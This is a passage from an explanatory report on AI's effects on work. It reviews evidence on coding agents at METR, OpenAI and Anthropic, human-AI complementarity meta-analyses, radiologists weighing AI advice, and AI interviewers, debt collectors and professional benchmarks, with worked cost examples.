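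A manager who sees novices catch up might therefore hire more of them at lower pay, or might question what they contribute. The evidence suggests that they contribute something. If ChatGPT had done all the work in the writing experiment, people's grades without it should not have predicted their grades with it. Noy and Zhang found that they still did, though access halved the correlation, from 0.49 to 0.25. The remaining correlation may be partly due to the fifth of participants who had access but chose not to use it. At Alibaba, the bottom fifth of workers still averaged a rating of 2.98 with the assistant, against 3.85 for the top fifth, although both groups handled most of their chats without its suggestions.

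The outage evidence is more helpful, because people who only forward drafts should not get faster when there are no drafts. It also supports the main reply to the sceptics, that an assistant can improve a firm's staff in ways that AI alone cannot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers learned and became more fluent in English, and that customers were more polite to them and asked for a manager less often. A 2023 draft of the study also reported that fewer workers quit.

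Retention is probably the weaker part of this reply. Suppose an assistant prevents five departures a year on a desk of 100 people, and each would have cost $5,000 in hiring and training. The firm saves $25,000 a year, but its annual wage bill at $30 an hour is about $6 million. AI alone would save both the wages and the whole cost of turnover. Better retention makes a worker with AI cheaper than a worker without it, but it does little to help that worker compete with AI alone.

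Learning could matter more if workers can use what they learn on problems the AI can't solve, but there is little evidence on this yet. In the games experiment, people who had watched the AI design a game went on to make more creative and polished games themselves, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in what players would pay, and the AI's games still sold for more. In Alibaba's second experiment, workers who supervised the AI agent got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled entirely themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers having more attention to spare, because the agent had taken over some of the other chats. That is a benefit of automating part of the job and doesn't show that the workers learned anything.

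Firms may also need people to keep teaching the AI. The assistant in the first support study learned from good workers' conversations, and it helped less with problems for which it had few examples. New products bring new problems, and a support desk without people would produce no examples of good workers solving them. This gives a firm a reason to keep its experts, but less reason to keep novices, who gain the most from the assistant. However, a firm that stops hiring novices will eventually have to find its experts elsewhere.

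## Programmers, from coding assistants to coding agents

In 2022, the typical AI tool for programmers suggested the next few lines of code while the programmer typed. In 2026, a programmer can describe a bug in plain English and leave an agent to find the cause, rewrite the code and run the tests. Probably no other large occupation has moved so far from accepting suggestions to handing over whole tasks. The change has also made the effect of AI harder to measure, and much of the recent evidence comes from two companies that sell coding agents.

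### Experiments with early assistants

The largest randomised experiments on programmers tested coding assistants, the older kind of tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, so the technology is much older than the published paper.

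Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the shared code. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so the gain could have been small or very large. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and, like novices on the support desks, gained more from it.

The 26% applies to people who used Copilot, and many of those with access did not. If access raises a group's average output by 10% but only 40% of the group use the tool, the estimated gain per user is 25%. A company that buys a licence for everyone should expect a smaller average gain, at least until more of its staff use the tool. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

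METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with a different kind of programmer. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

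Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI makes them.

Part of the explanation is that these developers spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, so they were already fast and had a lot of information that the AI lacked. Employees who are new to a company's code have more to gain from suggestions, which may be why the Copilot trials had such different results. The measures also differed, since the Copilot trials counted pull requests and this study recorded the time per task.

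### Why METR struggled to measure the speed-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that AI now saved both groups time, though neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
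| Copilot trials, from 2022 | 4,867 | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025: original developers | 10 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025: new developers | 47 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the gain, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

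Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would show a 25% saving, but if the developer held back the five tasks where AI helps, it would show none. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Their reluctance suggests that they found AI useful, but developers in the first trial thought so too, and they were wrong about their speed. METR concluded that it needed a different study design. Other researchers will probably have the same problem in any occupation where people are used to AI.

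### From suggestions to whole tasks

Much of the field evidence on agents therefore compares output before and after adoption. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Companies that used it merged 39% more pull requests relative to the trend at companies that did not yet use it. They reversed merged changes about as often as before.

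Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted the agent's work more often than inexperienced ones, the reverse of the pattern for suggested lines of code. Delegating a task well requires specifying it clearly and recognising a bad result, and both probably get easier with experience. If so, the earlier finding that AI assistants help novices most may not hold for agents.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a comparison of open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code stayed more complex and kept triggering more warnings from automatic checks, which the researchers think slowed later work. A company that pays people to tidy up its code might avoid the problem, but it would have to count their wages as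 part of the agent's cost.

For more recent agents, the most detailed figures come from AI companies studying their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) pointed out that this figure measures running time and doesn't mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues.

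The share of tasks that agents finish is more informative. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

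These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent had a reasonable chance of succeeding. Some of the improvement since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing suitable tasks. But they may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the percentages understate the progress.

An invented example shows why the differences between types of work matter. Suppose a researcher costs $200 an hour and a task would take three hours, or $600. Having an agent try it costs $100, and the researcher needs half an hour, another $100, to check the result. If the agent failed, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

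| Agent's success rate | Expected cost of delegating | Cost of checking per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $650 | $133 |
| 46% | $524 | $185 |
| 79% | $326 | $476 |

On these numbers, delegating is more efficient than doing the task by hand once the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. At a 25% success rate, the researcher would do better without the agent. In practice, a failed attempt may need only a hint or a small correction, which would make delegating worthwhile at lower success rates.

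The last column follows the same pattern as the support tickets: as the agent improves, each failure costs more to find.

### Six hours of agents for every hour of staff

Anthropic's study of its own workforce covers more of the company and gives more detail on hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Three agents running for one hour count as three hours, so this figure, like OpenAI's, measures time, not output.

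A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers had described something closer to assistance. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to it. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, so in those tasks Claude was not replacing anyone.

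Output per person, measured in commits (saved changes to the code), has since risen to about five times its December 2025 level. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that more commits do not necessarily mean better software. Engineers may simply save their work in smaller pieces when an agent writes the code.

A more careful study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, engineers added much more code after they adopted agents, and their colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to start a large project has a good reason to try an agent then and would have written more code anyway. Counting deletions and reversals also misses any mistakes that nobody has noticed.

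The study also reports more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. I put less weight on these as evidence about AI at work, because Anthropic's products were selling fast and its salespeople would probably have closed more deals even if their tools had not changed.

### Fewer juniors among the new hires

The share of junior staff in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes these figures from the study, notes that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If the technical departments only doubled, they would still have a third more juniors than before. But Anthropic would have to be hiring three times as many technical staff to hire the same number of juniors as before.

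A fast-growing company might want more senior people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as needing managers. But some of Anthropic's managers do say that AI was the reason. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of it, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Junior numbers also grew more slowly in the roles where people used Claude for more complex work. (Whether young programmers elsewhere are losing jobs is a separate question, which needs payroll data from many firms.)

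Wilmers and colleagues also found that managers now care more about autonomy and judgment, and less about technical expertise in a particular field. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes this to mean that agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks but cannot yet replace a senior engineer's judgment. Hochstein, a software engineer who does not work for Anthropic, also worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. This is hard for companies to fix alone, because each can hope to hire seniors whom another company has trained.

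### How far to trust the two companies

OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude, so both gain if other firms believe that agents can do much of the work. Anthropic's study came out shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports what outside researchers told the Guardian about it. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study read like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares", and that no outside auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to shift programming to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

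Posada's criticism is a reason to discount the productivity claims, because the companies choose what to measure and benefit from reporting large gains. It applies less to the hiring figures, since a company gains little by announcing that it has fewer openings for graduates. OpenAI also published the 25% success rate, even though it is poor publicity.

A bigger problem is that few firms could copy what these companies do. By the November report, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but its customers pay those prices or close to them. A firm that pays a programmer $150,000 a year would need a very large gain in output to justify spending four times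 as much on agents.

This level of use is new even for OpenAI, where the median was a little over $600 a day in mid-August. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found about the growth rate that these two figures imply. Habits and staffing have had little time to settle, so data from October may not describe how either company will work in a year.

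People also disagree about what agents can do beyond well-defined tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by researchers outside the AI companies, reports that leading agents perform poorly when they have to decide for themselves what to investigate. This is compatible with OpenAI's September report, in which high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what agents produced and people still chose the research priorities.

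### Human attention as the bottleneck

If agents write most of the code, the time people need to direct and check them limits how much a team can finish. At Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. (Some press accounts turn this into 22% of employees' working time, which is a different measure.)

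Hochstein highlights the study's estimate that, in engineering and research, it would take 424 hours to read what one person's agents produce in a week, more than ten times a 40-hour work week. Much of this text probably doesn't need reading, just as a manager doesn't need to watch an employee type. But because nobody could read all of it, "a human reviews the agent's work" can mean anything from carefully reading every change to glancing at a summary.

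Suppose a change to a program takes four hours to write and one hour to review. An engineer who does both finishes eight changes in a 40-hour week. If agents do all the writing, and giving them instructions takes no time, the engineer can review 40 changes a week. Agents that write twice as fast would not raise that number, because the engineer has no more hours. Cutting the review to half an hour would double it to 80.

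Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, so the 80% figure alone does not show that Anthropic is losing much. Keeping the agents busy would matter if changes that customers want are waiting to be made.

### Augmented, or what is left after automation?

Under the earlier definitions, a task is partly automated when an engineer sets it, an agent writes the code and the engineer reviews the result. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, 20% of staff said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes. As with L'Oréal's advisers, one could call this way of working augmentation or automation, depending on how broadly one defines the task. Whether the firm will still need these workers depends on what their direction and review add.

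The bottleneck supports both a hopeful and a gloomy answer. In the example above, an hour of the engineer's time now produces a whole change, up from a fifth of one. This is consistent with agents making human judgment more valuable, as cheaper computing did for nonroutine work in Autor, Levy and Murnane's model. But the company also has more to gain from needing less of the engineer's time. If it could safely drop the review, its output would no longer depend on how many engineers it had.

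Anthropic's staff are already looking for ways to reduce the human supervision that agents need. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts through other agents' requests for attention, and agents that review one another's output. If these tools work, each engineer can supervise more agents, and the number of jobs will depend on demand, as it does on the support desk. In the example, five engineers used to produce 40 changes a week and one can now review that many, so all five keep their jobs only if the company has a use for 200 changes a week. A company that is tripling in size might need that many, but a bank with a stable set of internal programs might not.

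One team at Anthropic shows what can happen when review is no longer worth the effort. "An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team automated this task with AI, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. The company was short of staff at the time.

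People still seem to contribute a lot to harder tasks. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, because a researcher who steps in doesn't learn whether the agent would have recovered alone. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar division of labour in eight cases from OpenAI and academic partners. Agents updated and sped up old scientific programs, while much of the human work shifted to verifying the results, since the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

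In January, Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, made a more general version of this argument in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). He said Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, so human oversight is worth more on those tasks. OpenAI's estimated success rate on its longest reported tasks has since more than doubled, and the need for oversight will protect engineers only as long as they can find harder tasks that are worth doing.

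The clearest example of people keeping part of a task is at OpenAI, which had Codex investigate changes that had slowed ChatGPT down. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that in just over three months the agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations, found the cause in over 600 and proposed around 400 fixes. Engineers shipped about 15 of those fixes exactly as Codex wrote them, and about 50 of the fixes they shipped matched or drew on its suggestions. The figures don't show how many of the other proposals were wrong and how many were not worth an engineer's time to check.

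## AI working alone compared with AI working with a person

An engineer who edits an AI agent's fix before shipping it has helped only if the edited version is better than the original. Few studies check this, because most have no group in which AI works alone.

Call the performance of the person alone H, of AI alone A, and of the two together P. Then

improvement on the unaided person = P − H

complementarity gain = P − (the larger of H and A)

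The complementarity gain is the amount by which a person with AI outperforms the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one group of experiments. People had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Improvement on the person | Complementarity gain |
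|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The advice made people more accurate on both tasks, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better still by accepting all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

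A pair with no complementarity gain can still be the cheapest of the three options. If the pair in the earlier support-ticket example had made as many errors as the worker alone, it would have cost $3.60 a ticket, compared with $3.70 for the weaker AI alone and $6.60 for the worker alone, because checking a draft is much quicker than writing one. But once the AI alone is more accurate than the worker, a firm that uses a pair with no gain pays a wage without getting fewer errors than the AI would make alone.

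### The average result is a loss

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 comparisons of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

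The average combines tasks with very different results. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. The creative result rests on only 34 comparisons, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results varied even more with whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the person was better, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

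Most of the AI in those experiments was an older type that could classify or predict but not write. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed up in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis*, which includes only studies of generative AI. They used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, and they plan to keep updating the results. The first release covers 420 papers.

| | Pair compared with the person alone | Pair compared with the better of the two |
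|---|---|---|
| Experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly older AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Generative AI, as of October 2026 | +0.53 | −0.35 |

(Differences are in standard deviations.)

The two confidence intervals for the complementarity gain overlap, and the tasks and participants differ, so the results don't show that teamwork is getting worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the newer estimate of the loss to 0.20. But generative AI, which was supposed to be much easier to work with, has not turned the average loss into a gain.

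Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis tested AI alone, so the second column is based on far less evidence than the first. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed work, and because peer review is slow, most of these experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. The researchers' own checks on the AI agents were small, though an audit of 30 papers by another company's model found no wrong numbers.

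Two features of the method probably make pairs of a person and an AI look worse than they are. Each pair is compared with the better of the two solo scores, and when scores are noisy, the higher one tends to be partly due to luck, which sets the standard slightly too high. Both analyses also leave out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, where we would expect the largest gains.

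In more than 95% of the systems in the older experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the newer analysis, pairs with some division of labour had better complementarity gains than pairs without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

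### How good advice can fail to help a radiologist

The most detailed evidence on why AI advice is wasted comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed old cases. For each case, the radiologist saw the X-ray either by itself, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

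The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it rated the patient with the condition as more likely to have it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' own would have done so 88% of the time. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average they became no more accurate, and they took 4% longer.

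The average conceals help on some cases and harm on others. The AI's estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when it was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before advice

Someone who used the advice perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the AI's evidence that their own reading of the X-ray had missed. The radiologists' estimated b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. This error, called automation neglect, cannot explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

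The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 30%. The AI gives a score that is three times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. If the score is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 30%. A radiologist who gave the score full weight as new evidence would raise the estimate to 56%. Even a weight of 0.26 would raise it to 36%. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease, which makes treatment worthwhile above 33%. With the AI's score, the radiologist would therefore treat a patient whom they would otherwise have correctly left untreated.

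Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether a radiologist, the AI, or both should read each X-ray for one condition, airspace opacity, if a radiologist costs $10 a case and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, they should work with the AI on many more cases.

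In light of such results, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation between the work of AI and the work of radiologists. Their editorial is described by RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that published it.

Those radiologists hadn't had months to practice with the AI, and they might have learned to use it better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, although the number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. People clearly adjust how much weight they give to AI, but a falling rejection rate could mean better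 judgment or less effort. The study also had no group of patients whose scans were read by AI alone.

People and AI can also be combined without asking the people to weigh advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses by medical professionals and AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. This gain came from complementarity, since people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. But the best results needed several people and several models, and a hospital would have to pay for all those opinions on every patient.

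### When AI replaces the person in a conversation

Unlike X-rays, job applicants and borrowers might respond differently to an AI than to a person. Two large field experiments tested what happened when firms had AI talk to them instead of a person.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

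Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. Job starts rose by 18%, and the number still employed after a month by 17%. The extra hires didn't drop out sooner, which suggests that recruiters weren't just being more lenient about interviews they hadn't conducted themselves. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive.

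Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the actual result mainly to consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and its interviews varied less, so the recruiters had better information to compare. The AI also had failures that a person wouldn't: 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems.

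The experiment measured AI against people at interviewing, with people still making the decision. It had no group in which a recruiter and an AI interviewed together, and none in which AI made the hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. (After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company.)

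People did better than AI at debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan, about $42, to AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. The study compared debts just below the limit with debts just above it. After a month, the lender had collected less on the debts left to AI, by 9% of the overdue amount. After a year, the gap was still about 5%.

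The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI called one group of borrowers until the fifth day and people took over on the sixth, while only people called the other group.

| Days overdue | Shortfall in the group that AI called first, as a share of the overdue amount |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.8% |

The remaining 0.8% gap barely shrank over the next 11 months. On a late payment of $100, that is only 80 cents, which a lender might accept losing in exchange for several days without human callers. But borrowers whom AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. After subtracting callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found that AI was still worse for the lender than human callers, except on smaller debts, where they did equally well. Their calculation left out the costs of recruiting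 and training callers and of developing the software.

The results could differ because AI can ask questions but can't persuade, or just as plausibly because the technology was different. The lender's AI dates from around 2021, before ChatGPT, and its conversations with borrowers were 31 seconds shorter than those of human callers. The biggest of several upgrades during the study raised the amount collected in the first five days by three percentage points. People then collected three points less on day six, because the AI had left them the harder cases, so total collections hardly changed. A much better AI might raise the total, but no comparable experiment has tested a current model on debtors.

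### Benchmarks against professionals

Most comparisons between the latest models and professionals come from benchmarks. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task produces a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and judges compare the AI's version with the professional's without knowing which is which. In one update, judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in about 74% of comparisons.

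More recent scores come from a version run by an independent testing company. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, first with a rating of 1866. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains that in the preceding version the work of human experts has a rating of about 1000. If that still holds, the standard formula gives

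expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−866 ÷ 400)) ≈ 99%

This figure is less reliable than the 74%, even though it is newer, because the judges in this version are AI models, which may prefer work that resembles their own. The formula also assumes that the scale remains valid over a very wide gap. Still, it would be hard to argue that the best models are behind the average professional on tasks like these.

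Work that is better on average can still contain mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, met all the experts' criteria on only 33.2% of tasks. The answers from that model, GPT-6 Astra, may be closer to correct than this score suggests. If an answer had to meet 12 criteria and had a 91% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only about a third of the time. Most failed answers would then have one or two faults, which a person might be able to fix quickly. The score doesn't measure whether a person would find those faults, or how often a professional would meet every criterion.

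None of these benchmarks includes a professional working with the AI, so they can't measure a complementarity gain. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general failing of AI evaluation and that it pushes developers towards replacing people. Testing people and AI together is slower and more expensive than testing AI alone, because evaluators have to recruit people again for every new model. They suggest using simulated people for early tests, but acknowledge that current simulations probably leave out much of what makes real users difficult, such as tiredness and bias.

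### What a person may still add

The benchmarks also give the AI nearly all the information it needs, which removes one of the main reasons to keep a person. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who had the patient's history, which the AI did not have, came 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The advantage people get from seeing a history that the AI lacks may not last. Software can read such records, but privacy law and practical difficulties make them hard to obtain for training. A firm that connects an AI agent to its customer records removes the same advantage from its support workers. Workers are more likely to keep an advantage that comes from information nobody has written down, such as what a regular client said over lunch.

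People can also be more persuasive than AI, at least when asking for something unwelcome. On the first call that borrowers answered, 21 percentage points fewer promised to pay when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. A more fluent AI wouldn't necessarily solve that. They cite an experiment by Luo and co-authors (2019), in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did when customers weren't told they were talking to an AI. When the AI disclosed this at the start of the call, its success rate fell by 80%. The AI was just as skilled in both cases, so the drop reflects how customers felt about dealing with a machine.

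People's feelings about dealing with AI depend heavily on the situation. When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants a choice of interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as likely to recommend the company as those interviewed by a person, and they reported gender discrimination about half as often. Players in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment paid no more for a game when they knew a person had designed it. But at Alibaba, customers gave clearly lower ratings to chats that the AI agent handled alone. People seem to care less about whether a person is involved when they want a job or a game than when they have a complaint or an unpaid debt.

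In some cases, only some customers may prefer dealing with a person. The applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. A firm might similarly keep human staff for its most valuable customers and give everyone else AI.

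In professional services, a client who doesn't trust good advice gets no benefit from it. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang and co-authors (2026) in which clients relied more on advice, and got more value from it, when a human specialist was involved than when it came from AI alone. This gain differs from those in the X-ray study because the specialist could add value without improving the advice, simply because the client acts on it. Whether a firm keeps the specialist then depends on whether clients will pay enough extra to cover the salary, and on how long they keep trusting AI less. In the hospitals, radiologists' resistance to the AI fell by more than half in about two years.

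The case for accountability is harder to test. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor and don't operate alone. A rule of this kind keeps a person in the task even if the complementarity gain is negative. It is less clear that responsibility makes people more accurate. Radiologists in the experiment lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, which suggests that they didn't ignore good advice out of fear of being blamed for a missed disease. That fear would have led them to raise their estimates when the AI's was higher but not lower them when it was lower. The test is weak because the cases were old and nobody could sue.

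According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, radiologists spend most of their time on activities other than reading images, such as talking to patients and colleagues. An AI that read every scan better on its own would take over that task but leave much of the job.

### What happens to the gain as AI improves

A person who checks an AI's work can correct its mistakes and can also spoil its correct answers. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, then

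gain over AI alone = c × e − h × (1 − e)

Suppose a support worker corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 100 tickets | Errors introduced per 100 tickets | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The worker is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the worker has fewer errors to fix and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, so below an AI error rate of about 4%, the worker makes the service worse. The firm would drop the checks well before that, because at a 5% error rate they cost $150 per hundred tickets and prevent only $24 of errors.

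This matches the 2024 meta-analysis, in which pairs of a person and an AI gained if the person was better alone and lost if the AI was. The meta-analysis compared different tasks rather than following one task over time, so it doesn't prove that any particular task will go from gain to loss as AI improves. Chess is the best-known case where people could follow one task as the machines improved.

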